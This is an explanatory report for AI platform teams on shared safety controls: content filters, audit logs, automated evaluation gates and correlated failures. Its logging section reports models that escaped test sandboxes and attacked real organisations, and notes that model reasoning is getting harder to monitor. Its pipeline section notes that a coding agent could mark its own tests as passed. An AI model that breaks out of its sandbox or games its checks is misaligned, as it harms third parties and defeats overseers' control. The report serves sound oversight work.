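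These numbers also help in deciding whether an application should shut down or let requests through unfiltered when its filter fails. At a million requests a month, the retailer gets about 1,400 an hour, one or two of them harmful. If the filter fails for an hour, letting requests through is probably right for a shop. A service that helps people handle dangerous chemicals might reasonably shut down for that hour.

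### Errors in different languages

Filters can work much better in some languages than in others. Microsoft trained and tested its core text filters on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to run their own tests.

Mistakes happen in the tested languages too. Pierre-Yves (2025), in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, complained that Azure's filter had blocked a harmless French instruction telling a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". We can't tell from one complaint how common such mistakes are. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* says the company's adjustable filters may block harmless content and miss harmful content, but doesn't give a rate for either.

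A filter's overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness in one language. Suppose 95% of harmful requests are in English and 5% are in Polish. A filter that catches 90% of the English ones and only half of the Polish ones still catches 88% overall. If the retailer opens a Polish shop, that filter will miss half of the harmful requests there, and because every application shares it, no other team's filter will catch the ones it misses.

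A platform team can measure mistaken blocks by running a filter that flags requests without blocking them. Microsoft's "annotate" setting allows this for models but not for agents, and Model Armor's inspect-only mode also allows it. The team needs a record of the flagged requests so that people can read a sample and count the harmless ones. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a sample of 1,000 ordinary requests will contain about ten mistakes, enough for a rough estimate.

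Harmful requests that the filter misses are much harder to measure in live traffic. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. The team therefore has to test the filter on harmful examples it writes or collects, separately for each language it serves. A translated test set is a start, but it may leave out local slang and slurs.

### Which controls to enforce and which to tune

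The best controls to enforce in every application are those that software can check without interpreting language. Microsoft, for example, has built-in policy rules that limit which models developers can deploy. A model is either on the approved list or not, so the platform will apply the list correctly even if the list itself is bad.

Spending caps work the same way. One team may need a higher cap than another, but adding up a bill takes no judgement. A cap can stop an agent that is stuck calling a model thousands of times. The platform can also run agent-written code in a sealed environment with no connection to the customer database. If the isolation is sound, the code can't read customers' addresses, whatever the agent writes or a user asks for. These controls also limit the damage from harmful requests that a filter misses.

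Content filters need more adjustment for each application. A rule that removes every address from an answer may suit a public chatbot, but it would stop the retailer's order assistant from telling a customer where a parcel is going. The workplace messaging company Slack lets each customer's administrators set the content filters for its AI features to "Maximum", "Default" or "None", partly so that the filters don't block legitimate questions about company policy or security. Slack keeps its other protections on even at "None".

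Google also suggests using a cheap Gemini model to check prompts and answers against the customer's own instructions. The retailer could tell it that questions about poisoned pets are acceptable and should get the number of an emergency vet. This costs more and takes longer than a ready-made filter, but the team that knows the shoppers can define what counts as harmful.

How much a platform team should put in its central guardrail depends on who can override it. Because Bedrock applies the strictest setting, an organization-wide guardrail has to suit the application that legitimately needs the fewest restrictions, such as a tool that helps moderators review abusive messages. The platform team can keep that guardrail narrow and let other teams add to it, or write separate policies for different groups of accounts. On Microsoft's platform, the platform team can start with a stricter default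 and let other teams loosen it, but then has to keep checking which teams have changed it and why.

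## What should an AI platform record by default?

If a product team loosens a filter, the platform team may need to know months later who changed it, why, and what the application did afterwards. It can find out only if the platform recorded this at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a record that links technical events to people's decisions, including approvals and waivers.

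Ordinary logs usually record the technical details of an agent's actions better than the context behind them. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) lists three questions they tend to leave open after an agent makes a mistake: what the model saw, why it picked a particular tool and whose authority it acted under.

### One wrong refund, field by field

Suppose a customer of the online retailer buys ten lamps for €400 and wants to return one. The order assistant refunds €400 instead of €40. An employee has to approve any refund above €100, and one did. The accounts team notices the mistake three weeks later. A useful record would look something like this:

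| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Customer 5512, logged in as usual | Did a thief use the account? |
| Model and prompt version | Same model and system prompt for two months | Did a change to either cause the mistake? |
| Input | "One of my lamps is cracked. Can I return it?" | Did the customer ask for too much? |
| Tools called | The order lookup, updated on Monday, returned a total of €400 and no price per lamp. The refund tool then sent €400 | Where did the wrong amount come from? |
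| Data touched | Order 1047 and a payment reference | Whose information did the agent use? |
| Filter decisions | Guardrail on, nothing blocked | Was the filter off, or did it find nothing? |
| Human approval | Employee 88 at 14:06, who saw the amount but not the customer's message | Who could have stopped it, and what did they know? |
| Outcome | €400 paid at 14:07 | How much does the retailer need to recover? |

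The customer asked about one lamp, so this wasn't fraud. The lookup tool returned only the order total, and the model refunded the only figure it had. The retailer should repair the tool and show the customer's message to whoever approves refunds. It can also search all refunds on multi-item orders since Monday for other customers it overpaid. Without a record of the tool's output, the team might have blamed the model and spent a week rewriting the prompt.

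*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, as well as the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the degree of autonomy the agent had at the time. For example, if an agent could issue refunds of up to €500 without approval, an investigator would need to know that no employee had seen a refund below that limit. A model's written reasoning can also help explain its choices, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of what models do.

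Approvals are often missing from existing records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined recorded agent runs from research benchmarks and found no timestamps and few approvals. The exception was a benchmark whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. Its 1,980 recorded runs contained 1,039 confirmations, which suggests approvals are easy to record when the task requires them. Commercial systems may keep better records than benchmarks do.

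*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording the responsible person, the approval, the time, the checks that ran, and how many times the agent has used each approval. Without that count, an agent that retries after an error could send the same approved refund twice, and both payments would look authorized.

They also want the log kept in a store that the agent can't modify. An agent with permission to tidy up files might delete its own log without intending to hide anything. A common safeguard is for software to add a code to each entry, calculated from the entry before it, so that changing or deleting an entry later leaves a detectable mismatch. In tests reported in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, much less than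 a typical content filter adds. But these codes can't reveal an action that was never logged.

### What current tools log from the start

The main documents on these defaults are AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, OpenAI's guide *Tracing*, Sentry's *Data Privacy*, Databricks' *Tracing OpenAI Agents* and the package page for *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*. Sentry sells software for finding errors in applications, and the OpenTelemetry package is an add-on that sends agent records to a monitoring system the customer chooses.

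| Tool | Default | What it records when on | Where the records go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Off | Full requests and answers, with metadata | The customer's own AWS account |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK (an agent framework) | On | Model calls, tool calls, guardrail checks and handoffs between agents | OpenAI's dashboard |
| Sentry's agent monitoring | On once installed | Metadata always, and prompts, answers and tool data unless the customer opts out | Sentry |
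| OpenTelemetry add-on | On once installed | Prompts and answers | The customer's monitoring system |
| MLflow on Databricks | Off on serverless clusters | Traces of agent runs | The customer's MLflow experiment |

Every request has to pass through the model service, which logs no prompts or answers unless the customer turns logging on. The agent framework logs a lot, but fewer than a fifth of organizations in Datadog's data use one. Bhatnagar writes in *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation* that AWS treats Bedrock logging as best practice, and the guide includes a template for turning it on. The evidence on opt-in protection suggests that many customers won't do so. The setting also covers only one account in one region, so a retailer with 20 accounts in two regions has 40 settings to get right.

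Bedrock sends logs only to storage in the same account and region. An administrator of that account could probably delete them, so a platform team that wants reliable evidence has to block deletion or copy the logs somewhere else.

A sample trace on the teaching site Panaversity shows roughly what OpenAI's framework would record about a refund. One agent looks up an order and hands the customer to a billing agent, which calls the refund tool. Each step has a start and end time, so the trace includes the timestamps that the benchmark runs lacked. OpenAI's list of default contents doesn't include human approvals, though a team can add them as custom events. A developer can turn off the whole trace with one environment variable, which leaves the platform team with no record from this layer.

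Retention periods vary too. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported the same default for Anthropic, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. Both companies also offer approved customers zero data retention, and OpenAI's tracing doesn't work for those customers. AWS says it stores Bedrock logs until the customer deletes the logging configuration. If the retailer had kept no log of its own, it would have had about nine days left to ask its provider about the refund, assuming the provider would hand over the data.

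### Prompts contain secrets

The more a log records, the more harm it can do if it leaks. Customers type card numbers and medical details into chat windows, and developers paste in passwords. If 300 applications log every prompt to one place, a thief who breaks into it can get the prompts from all of them. Courts can also ask for the log. Anthropic's retention terms allow it to keep data for longer "as required by law", and zero-retention agreements have a similar exception, so a legal demand may override a promise to delete.

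Log stores haven't always had secure defaults. Phoenix is a free tool that companies can run themselves to store agent traces. According to Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*, a version released on October 30, 2026 accepted connections only from its own machine by default, required a login for access from elsewhere and forced users to change the default administrator password. Teams on older versions had to set up these protections themselves. Datadog has a security rule that checks whether Bedrock logs are in a public storage bucket.

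One compromise is to record events without their content. OpenAI's framework has a setting that keeps an entry for each model and tool call but leaves out the inputs and outputs. In the lamp case, the record would show that the refund tool ran at 14:07 but not that it sent €400, and no one could find the cause. A platform team can recover much of the lost information by choosing a few fields that are safe enough to keep, such as the order number and the amount.

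Redaction keeps the conversation but removes the sensitive parts. Software is good at finding things with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and much worse at recognizing that "the blue house behind the school" is an address. Redaction can also remove evidence, for example if the software mistakes an order number for a phone number. It also has to cover the right fields. Sentry automatically scrubs passwords and card numbers from most of its data, but its documentation lists prompts, answers and tool data among the fields that are not protected by default.

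Settings that turn off the recording of sensitive data can also miss some copies of it. The developer panilya reported in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools* that OpenAI's content setting didn't cover agents that other agents use as tools. Another developer wrote in the forum post *Sensitive data in logs* that turning off traces worked, but the same data still appeared in OpenAI's separate dashboard logs. These are two users' reports, and OpenAI may have fixed the problems since. A platform team can easily check its own set-up by sending an invented card number through an application and then searching every log for it.

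Short retention limits how much a thief or a court can get, but it also removes the evidence of any mistake discovered after the records are deleted. Controlled access loses the least evidence because the platform keeps everything. Only a few named people can read the records, and the platform logs each time they do. However, a thief could still steal everything, and a product team with an urgent fault has to wait for someone with access to open the file.

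These measures work better together than alone. A reasonable default is to keep event data, including amounts and approvals, for a year or more, and to keep full content encrypted for about a month, with only a few people able to read it. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, which the company extends if it needs to investigate. They would also keep logs longer where an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. On that principle, the retailer should keep logs from its refund agent longer than logs from its product search.

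### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will make logging a legal duty for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change that period.

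These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment now in force, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, have until December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. The retailer's order assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a hiring tool on the same platform would be, so the platform team may find it simplest to build one log that satisfies the Act for both.

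Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly states the purposes logs must serve and lets the provider choose which fields to record. It does specify fields for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, a company could arguably comply with a log that doesn't name the person who approved a decision.

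### Who reads the logs?

Logs help later customers only if a person or a program reads them. There seems to be no good figure for how often logs lead to the discovery of AI incidents, but several cases from 2026 show that stored evidence can easily go unread.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). It found three incidents in which its models had attacked real organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

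TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. Spot checks can measure a common fault, such as a filter's mistaken blocks, but they are nearly useless for finding something this rare.

The targeted search missed a case too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public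 web addresses. Its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Routine monitoring apparently caught none of the four. The sample is small and skewed, since an incident that an alert stops within a minute is less likely to make the news. But the logs of the January case had been in storage for at least six months before anyone found them. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the incident, and one that kept them for only the AI Act's minimum period might not have had one either.

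AISI discovered its own incident sooner and from a different kind of record, its network traffic. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on July 28. An investigation then found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but its monitoring wasn't built to watch the test as it ran.

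AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The retailer could add similar monitoring on a small scale with a program that compares each refund with the price of the returned item and holds the payment if they differ. The program would have to get the price from the shop's product catalogue, because the order lookup returned only the total. It would have caught the lamp refund before the money left, though somebody would need to deal with the payments it holds.

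## Can safety tests run automatically for every team?

The order assistant refunded too much for the cracked lamp because an update to its lookup tool had removed the price of a single item. Testing a refund for one lamp out of ten before the update went live would have caught the mistake. Few teams would think of that test, but once they have written it, they can rerun it at every change. A platform team can run such tests automatically for all its applications by connecting an evaluation harness to the build pipeline.

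### How an evaluation harness runs a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free harness that the institute develops with Meridian Labs, which makes tools for testing AI. It comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, and teams can write their own. A test of the lamp refund would work like this:

1. The dataset holds the test cases. Each case has an input and a target, which is the ideal answer or some guidance for grading. Here the input is a customer's message about one cracked lamp from an order of ten, and the target is a refund of €40.
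2. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. It can be a single call to a model or a whole agent with tools. Here it runs the order assistant with a copy of the refund tool that records payments without making them.
3. The scorer compares the result with the target. It can look for matching text or ask a model to grade the answer. Here it should read the amount that reached the refund tool, because the assistant could promise the customer €40 and still send €400.
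4. Inspect writes a log with the settings, the overall score, and the input, output, target and score of every case.

Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* tells users to check that a run succeeded before using its results. By default, Inspect saves the log in a folder on the machine that ran the test. Build machines are often temporary, so a platform team has to send the logs to shared storage to keep them.

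### How a pipeline holds back a release

Developers usually change a copy of an application's code and then merge the copy into the main version, from which the company builds its releases. Code-hosting services can block the merge until certain checks pass. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a rule that makes a workflow, or series of automated steps, required across an organization. The platform team writes the workflow once, and GitHub runs it whenever a developer at the retailer proposes a change. The workflow runs the assistant's tests in Inspect and compares the score with a pass mark. If the score is too low, the workflow fails and GitHub blocks the merge.

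The platform team can first try the rule in "Evaluate" mode, as GitHub (2023) recommends. This mode works like the audit-only mode for cloud policy rules.

These gates were built for ordinary software tests, and there are ways around them. GitHub lets the platform team allow chosen people to bypass a rule. It also offers a simpler check that only reads a pass or fail status. Unless the platform team names the one app allowed to report that status, anyone who can edit the code can set it by hand, so a coding agent with the same access could presumably mark its own work as passed.

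GitLab's *Pipeline execution policies* describes a similar feature on a rival service. The platform team can put its test in a reserved stage at the start of every project's pipeline. If the test fails, GitLab skips all the later steps, including the release. Developers normally can't skip the test with the instruction that skips other pipelines. However, a failed test blocks the merge only if the project's "Pipelines must succeed" setting is on. Otherwise, the developer only gets a warning.

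The platform team also has to run the same tests on a schedule, to catch problems caused by new model versions and edited help pages. Agent tests can take hours, so a sensible compromise is to run a short set at every change and the full set every night.

### How harness settings change the score

A common test harness gives every application the same prompts, limits and scoring rules, so differences between scores are more likely to come from the applications. But the choice of settings can also change a score a lot.

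The best-documented case is now history. In 2023, users of a public ranking noticed that Meta's model LLaMA-65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. Three programs had run the same multiple-choice test, MMLU, in different ways:

| Program | What counted as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
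|---|---|---|---|
| The test's original code | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM | The letter the model wrote | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness | The most probable full answer, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA was the better model in two programs and the worse one in the third. EleutherAI has since changed its harness's method to match the original.

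Small differences in wording seem to matter less for recent models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four popular test programs and found that each used its own prompt for the same science test, with differing randomness settings. Trying different prompts and settings on one model gave average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that could easily be chance on a test of 198 questions. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared 18 published scores with its own reruns and found a median difference of about two points. But Dream-7B's score on a coding test fell from 57.9% to 44.5% because the original evaluation had used different rules for generating or cleaning up the code.

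Length limits and scoring rules can have much larger effects. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one model 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of eight tokens, because the limit cut off every answer, and 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024. Verma then changed only the rule for finding the final number in a single set of finished answers, and the score ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

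Inspect's defaults can cause the same kind of error. Its basic text-matching scorer looks for the target at the end of the output by default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer*. If the target is "40 euros" and the assistant replies "Your refund is 40 euros. Can I help with anything else?", the scorer marks a correct answer wrong.

An agent's results also depend on the software that supplies its tools and runs its loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one such program and 55.4% in another. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, the median gap between the best and worst of five programs was 8.6 points. But *InfoOrgBench* (2026) found gaps of at most 2.3 points for seven of nine models, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. A platform team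 can't tell beforehand how much the software will matter, so it should test each agent in the software that customers will use.

### Why broken safety tests can look like good results

A blank or unfinished answer lowers the score on a skill test, so somebody will probably investigate, but a test that counts harmful answers may record a blank one as safe. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models returned empty or cut-off replies. If a harness counted those as safe, an application could pass its safety test because the model service was failing. The gate should treat errors and empty or cut-off answers as unfinished tests, and hold the release until those tests have run properly.

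Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. A cheaper test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have made those models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were.

The choice of scorer matters even more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers from 13 open models to prompts from five safety tests. They then scored the same answers by each test's method. For the prompts from a test called ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

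| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers it rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Serious breaches of a written policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

If a platform team held back every model with more than 20% unsafe answers, this group of models would pass with the last scorer and fail with the other four. None of the scorers is simply correct, because they define harm differently. The platform team could have people grade a few hundred answers from its own applications and pick the scorer that agrees with those grades most often.

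Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because they tested only 13 models. The ranking of models was fairly stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. One model that its developers had trained further for finance moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the test. Product teams often customize models this way, so a good score for the original model may not apply to theirs.

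Inspect's default grader is also poorly suited to safety gates. When a test needs a model to grade the answers, Inspect uses the model being tested unless the user names another. A model that doesn't recognize its own answer as harmful may then pass it. Applications built on different models would also have different graders, and upgrading an application's model would change its grader too. A platform team can avoid this by choosing one grader for all teams.

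### How much does a perfect score prove?

Suppose the order assistant passes all 300 of its safety tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of 300 passes in a row is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An assistant that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At the usual 95% confidence, 300 tests without a failure can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, here 3/300.

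A 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the assistant fails less than once in a million uses, the retailer would need about three million tests without a failure. Automatic testing can't realistically provide that, so the retailer has good reason to put a hard limit on refunds as well.

Software can hide this uncertainty. One of Inspect's built-in confidence intervals depends on how much the scores vary, so after 300 identical passes it would put the failure rate at exactly zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval instead for pass-or-fail scores. For those 300 passes, it gives an upper limit of about 1.3%, slightly higher than the shortcut's.

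Both calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions. If the team chose difficult cases, the failure rate in ordinary use may be lower than in the tests.

### How retries let faulty releases through

AI systems don't give the same answer every time, so a sound application will sometimes fail a test by chance. If a release has to pass 50 tests and a sound application passes each one 99% of the time, the tests will block about 40% of sound releases (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and developers will soon ask for retries.

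Retries help faulty applications even more. Suppose a faulty assistant passes a test 30% of the time. The probability that it fails three times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If one pass in three tries is enough, the faulty assistant gets through 66% of the time. The table compares this rule with some alternatives, assuming that the tries are independent:

| Rule | Faulty assistant passes | Sound assistant passes |
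|---|---|---|
| One try | 30% | 99% |
| At least one pass in three | 66% | More than 99.99% |
| At least two passes in three | 22% | 99.97% |
| Three passes in three | 3% | 97% |

Requiring two passes out of three catches more faulty assistants and blocks fewer sound ones than a single try does, and its only drawback is the extra runs. Requiring three out of three catches nearly all the faulty assistants but blocks three times as many sound ones as a single try. Inspect supports all these rules, and by default it averages the repeated scores.

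Retries make some safety tests stricter but weaken others. One of Inspect's examples asks an agent to break into a practice computer and allows it three attempts. Success there reveals a dangerous ability, so extra attempts make the test more likely to detect it. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions* describes the "at least one success" score as answering "can the agent do this at all?" A release gate for refunds must check whether the assistant gets them right every time. A platform team that copies the three attempts from the hacking test into the refund test would unintentionally weaken the refund test.

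Developers can also rerun a failed workflow until it passes, so the platform team should keep the results of every run and apply its rule to all of them, not just the latest.

### Testing services in Singapore and the United States

Some governments have begun to offer testing to all their agencies. *Litmus* describes a service from GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's technology. The service tests the safety and security of AI applications, either in the build pipeline or through a website. GovTech still labels it a "proof of concept".

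GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that government teams can reach approved commercial models through a shared platform, PlatformAI. Teams that do so automatically get its built-in guardrails, called Sentinel. Litmus is GovTech's separate service for testing what teams have built. In a job advertisement on Careers@Gov, GovTech says it also aims to replace manual checklists with automated platform features and make compliance "invisible" to developers.

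The US government's platform works at an earlier stage. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, runs USAi, where agencies can try out AI models. According to FedScoop, the GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said agencies can compare models head to head, measure their biases and see their scores before they buy. These tests help an agency choose a model, but they don't cover the application the agency later builds with it.

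The tests are still being developed. In March 2026, the GSA announced a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to create clearer and more consistent tests for USAi. CAISI develops methods for measuring what AI models can do and how secure they are, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

These accounts describe what the services offer, not how many teams use them or what results they get. There seem to be no public figures on how many faulty applications Litmus or USAi has stopped, or on whether tested applications cause fewer incidents. The evidence from large companies is not much better. For example, Microsoft's 85% figure for central pipeline templates covers software builds in general and doesn't show how many run AI safety tests.

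A platform team could, with little effort, get a rough estimate of how well its tests catch faults. It could copy 20 applications, plant a known fault in each copy, such as a refund tool that ignores quantities, and run the copies through the pipeline. If the tests catch only six of the faults, they will probably miss many real faults of the same kinds.

### Generic tests or local tests?

A platform team can write or download a generic set of tests once and run it on every application. Such tests suit hazards that look much the same across applications. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different safety tests ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. This makes sense, because whether an answer breaches someone's privacy depends on who is asking and what they are allowed to know. The retailer's assistant should give a customer's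 address only to that customer, but a generic test doesn't specify which customer is logged in.

Generic tests can also fail to test the application itself if they call the model directly. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates how people might react to a product change and then recommends one of five actions. Its main model scored 0% with a generic prompt, because it suggested actions that weren't among the five, and 73% with the application's real prompt. With only 11 cases, the 73% is imprecise, but a gap between zero and eight out of 11 is very unlikely to be chance. A safety test that bypasses an application's real prompt could be just as misleading, making the application look either safer or less safe than it is.

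Local tests find the failures that matter to one application, but only a quarter of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a benchmark. Suppose a generic set covers every team and prevents 10% of the harm, while local tests prevent 50% of the harm for the quarter of teams that write them. The 10% and 50% are invented, but with these numbers local tests prevent 12.5% of the total harm, slightly more than the generic set. If the platform makes local tests so easy that half of the teams write them, they prevent 25%. Improving the generic set by that much would probably be harder.

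It therefore makes sense to share the work. For the retailer, it might divide like this:

| Platform team decides | Product team decides |
|---|---|
| When the tests run, and that they can't be skipped | Which failures would hurt its customers |
| The grading model, length limits and number of tries | The test cases and the right answer to each |
| How to treat errors and unfinished answers | Whether to set a higher pass mark than the minimum |
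| Where the logs go | Which past incidents become new tests |

GitLab's policies can enforce this division. By default, a project can't change the settings of a centrally required test, but the platform team can list exceptions. For example, the platform team could let the order assistant's developers choose the file of test cases while the pass mark and the number of tries stay fixed. GitLab advises against the reverse approach, in which teams can change everything except a list of protected settings, because any setting the platform team forgot to list would be unprotected.

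The platform team also needs a way to change its settings without confusing developers. If it replaces the grading model and the order assistant's score falls from 96% to 88%, developers can't tell whether the assistant got worse. The platform team can find out by running the old and new graders on the same stored answers, much as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did.

Product teams have to read some of the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates can hide important details. If the order assistant passes 95% of its refund tests, the failures may be scattered, or they may be all the orders paid for with a gift card. Inspect can report a separate score for each payment method, but only if someone has labelled each case with it.

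## What are the risks of putting safety controls in one place?

A platform team that runs the filters, logs and tests for every application can improve or break them all at once. In a correlated failure, many systems fail together because they depend on the same component.

Suppose a company has 1,000 applications, and in any month each has a 1% chance that its safety filter fails. On average ten filters fail, whether every team runs its own or all the teams share one. Sharing changes how far a month can stray from that average. If N applications each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them (0 if their failures are unrelated, 1 if they always fail together), then:

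variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance for independent failures. The bracket adds the effect of pairs, since each application can fail together with any of the N − 1 others. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance:

| Correlation between applications | Average failures a month | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
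| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

In the last row, nothing fails in 99 months out of 100, and in the other month all 1,000 applications fail. In the second row, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, so a small shared weakness matters when there are many applications.

Since the average stays the same, sharing a filter is worse only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones, which they often do. If one of the online retailer's assistants goes down, staff can answer its customers by phone, but there aren't enough staff to do this if all the assistants go down at once. However, an expert team can probably build a more reliable filter than most teams could alone. If the shared filter cuts the monthly risk from 1% to 0.2%, the average falls from ten failures to two. The shared filter is then better unless failing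 together makes each application's failure more than five times as harmful.

### Faulty updates

The security company CrowdStrike detects attacks with a program that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. A new type of detection rule could use 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Tests missed this because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st, as did the first rules CrowdStrike released. The July update contained a rule that checked the 21st value, so the sensor tried to read an item that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

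CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and it took ten days to get about 99% of the sensors back online. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but this setting didn't cover detection rules, so it didn't protect cautious customers from the update.

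Google had a similar failure on June 12, 2025, in Service Control, the program that checks requests to its cloud against quotas and other policies. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had released new code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout. Then someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread to every region within seconds and crashed the program worldwide.

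In December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out protection for its customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. But it also switched off an internal testing tool through a system that updates every server within seconds, which triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, nearly all requests to the sites of customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors (Cloudflare, 2025).

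All three companies released new code gradually but had a faster route for settings and data, and the fault spread by that route. AI filters depend on settings and data too, such as thresholds, lists of banned topics and the classifiers themselves. A platform team that tests its code carefully but changes a threshold for 300 applications in one step takes the same risk.

The remedy is to stage every change, including changes to settings. CrowdStrike now releases detection rules to successively larger groups of computers, and Cloudflare announced similar plans. Staging takes time, though, and these companies built fast routes because attackers move quickly. Suppose the retailer's platform team learns of a new way to trick its assistants. If it updates 1% of applications, waits an hour, expands the update to 10%, waits another hour and then updates the rest, 90% of the applications stay exposed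 for two hours. That delay is acceptable for most threats. But staging works only if the first group uses the new feature, as Google's rollout shows.

CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules. A customer can now wait until others have received a new rule, but waiting also delays the protection that rule provides.

### Lost availability

A shared control can also stop working when a service it depends on fails. Late on October 19, 2025, programs in AWS's Virginia region couldn't connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a program that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. AWS runs several copies of this program. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted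 the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to restore the addresses.

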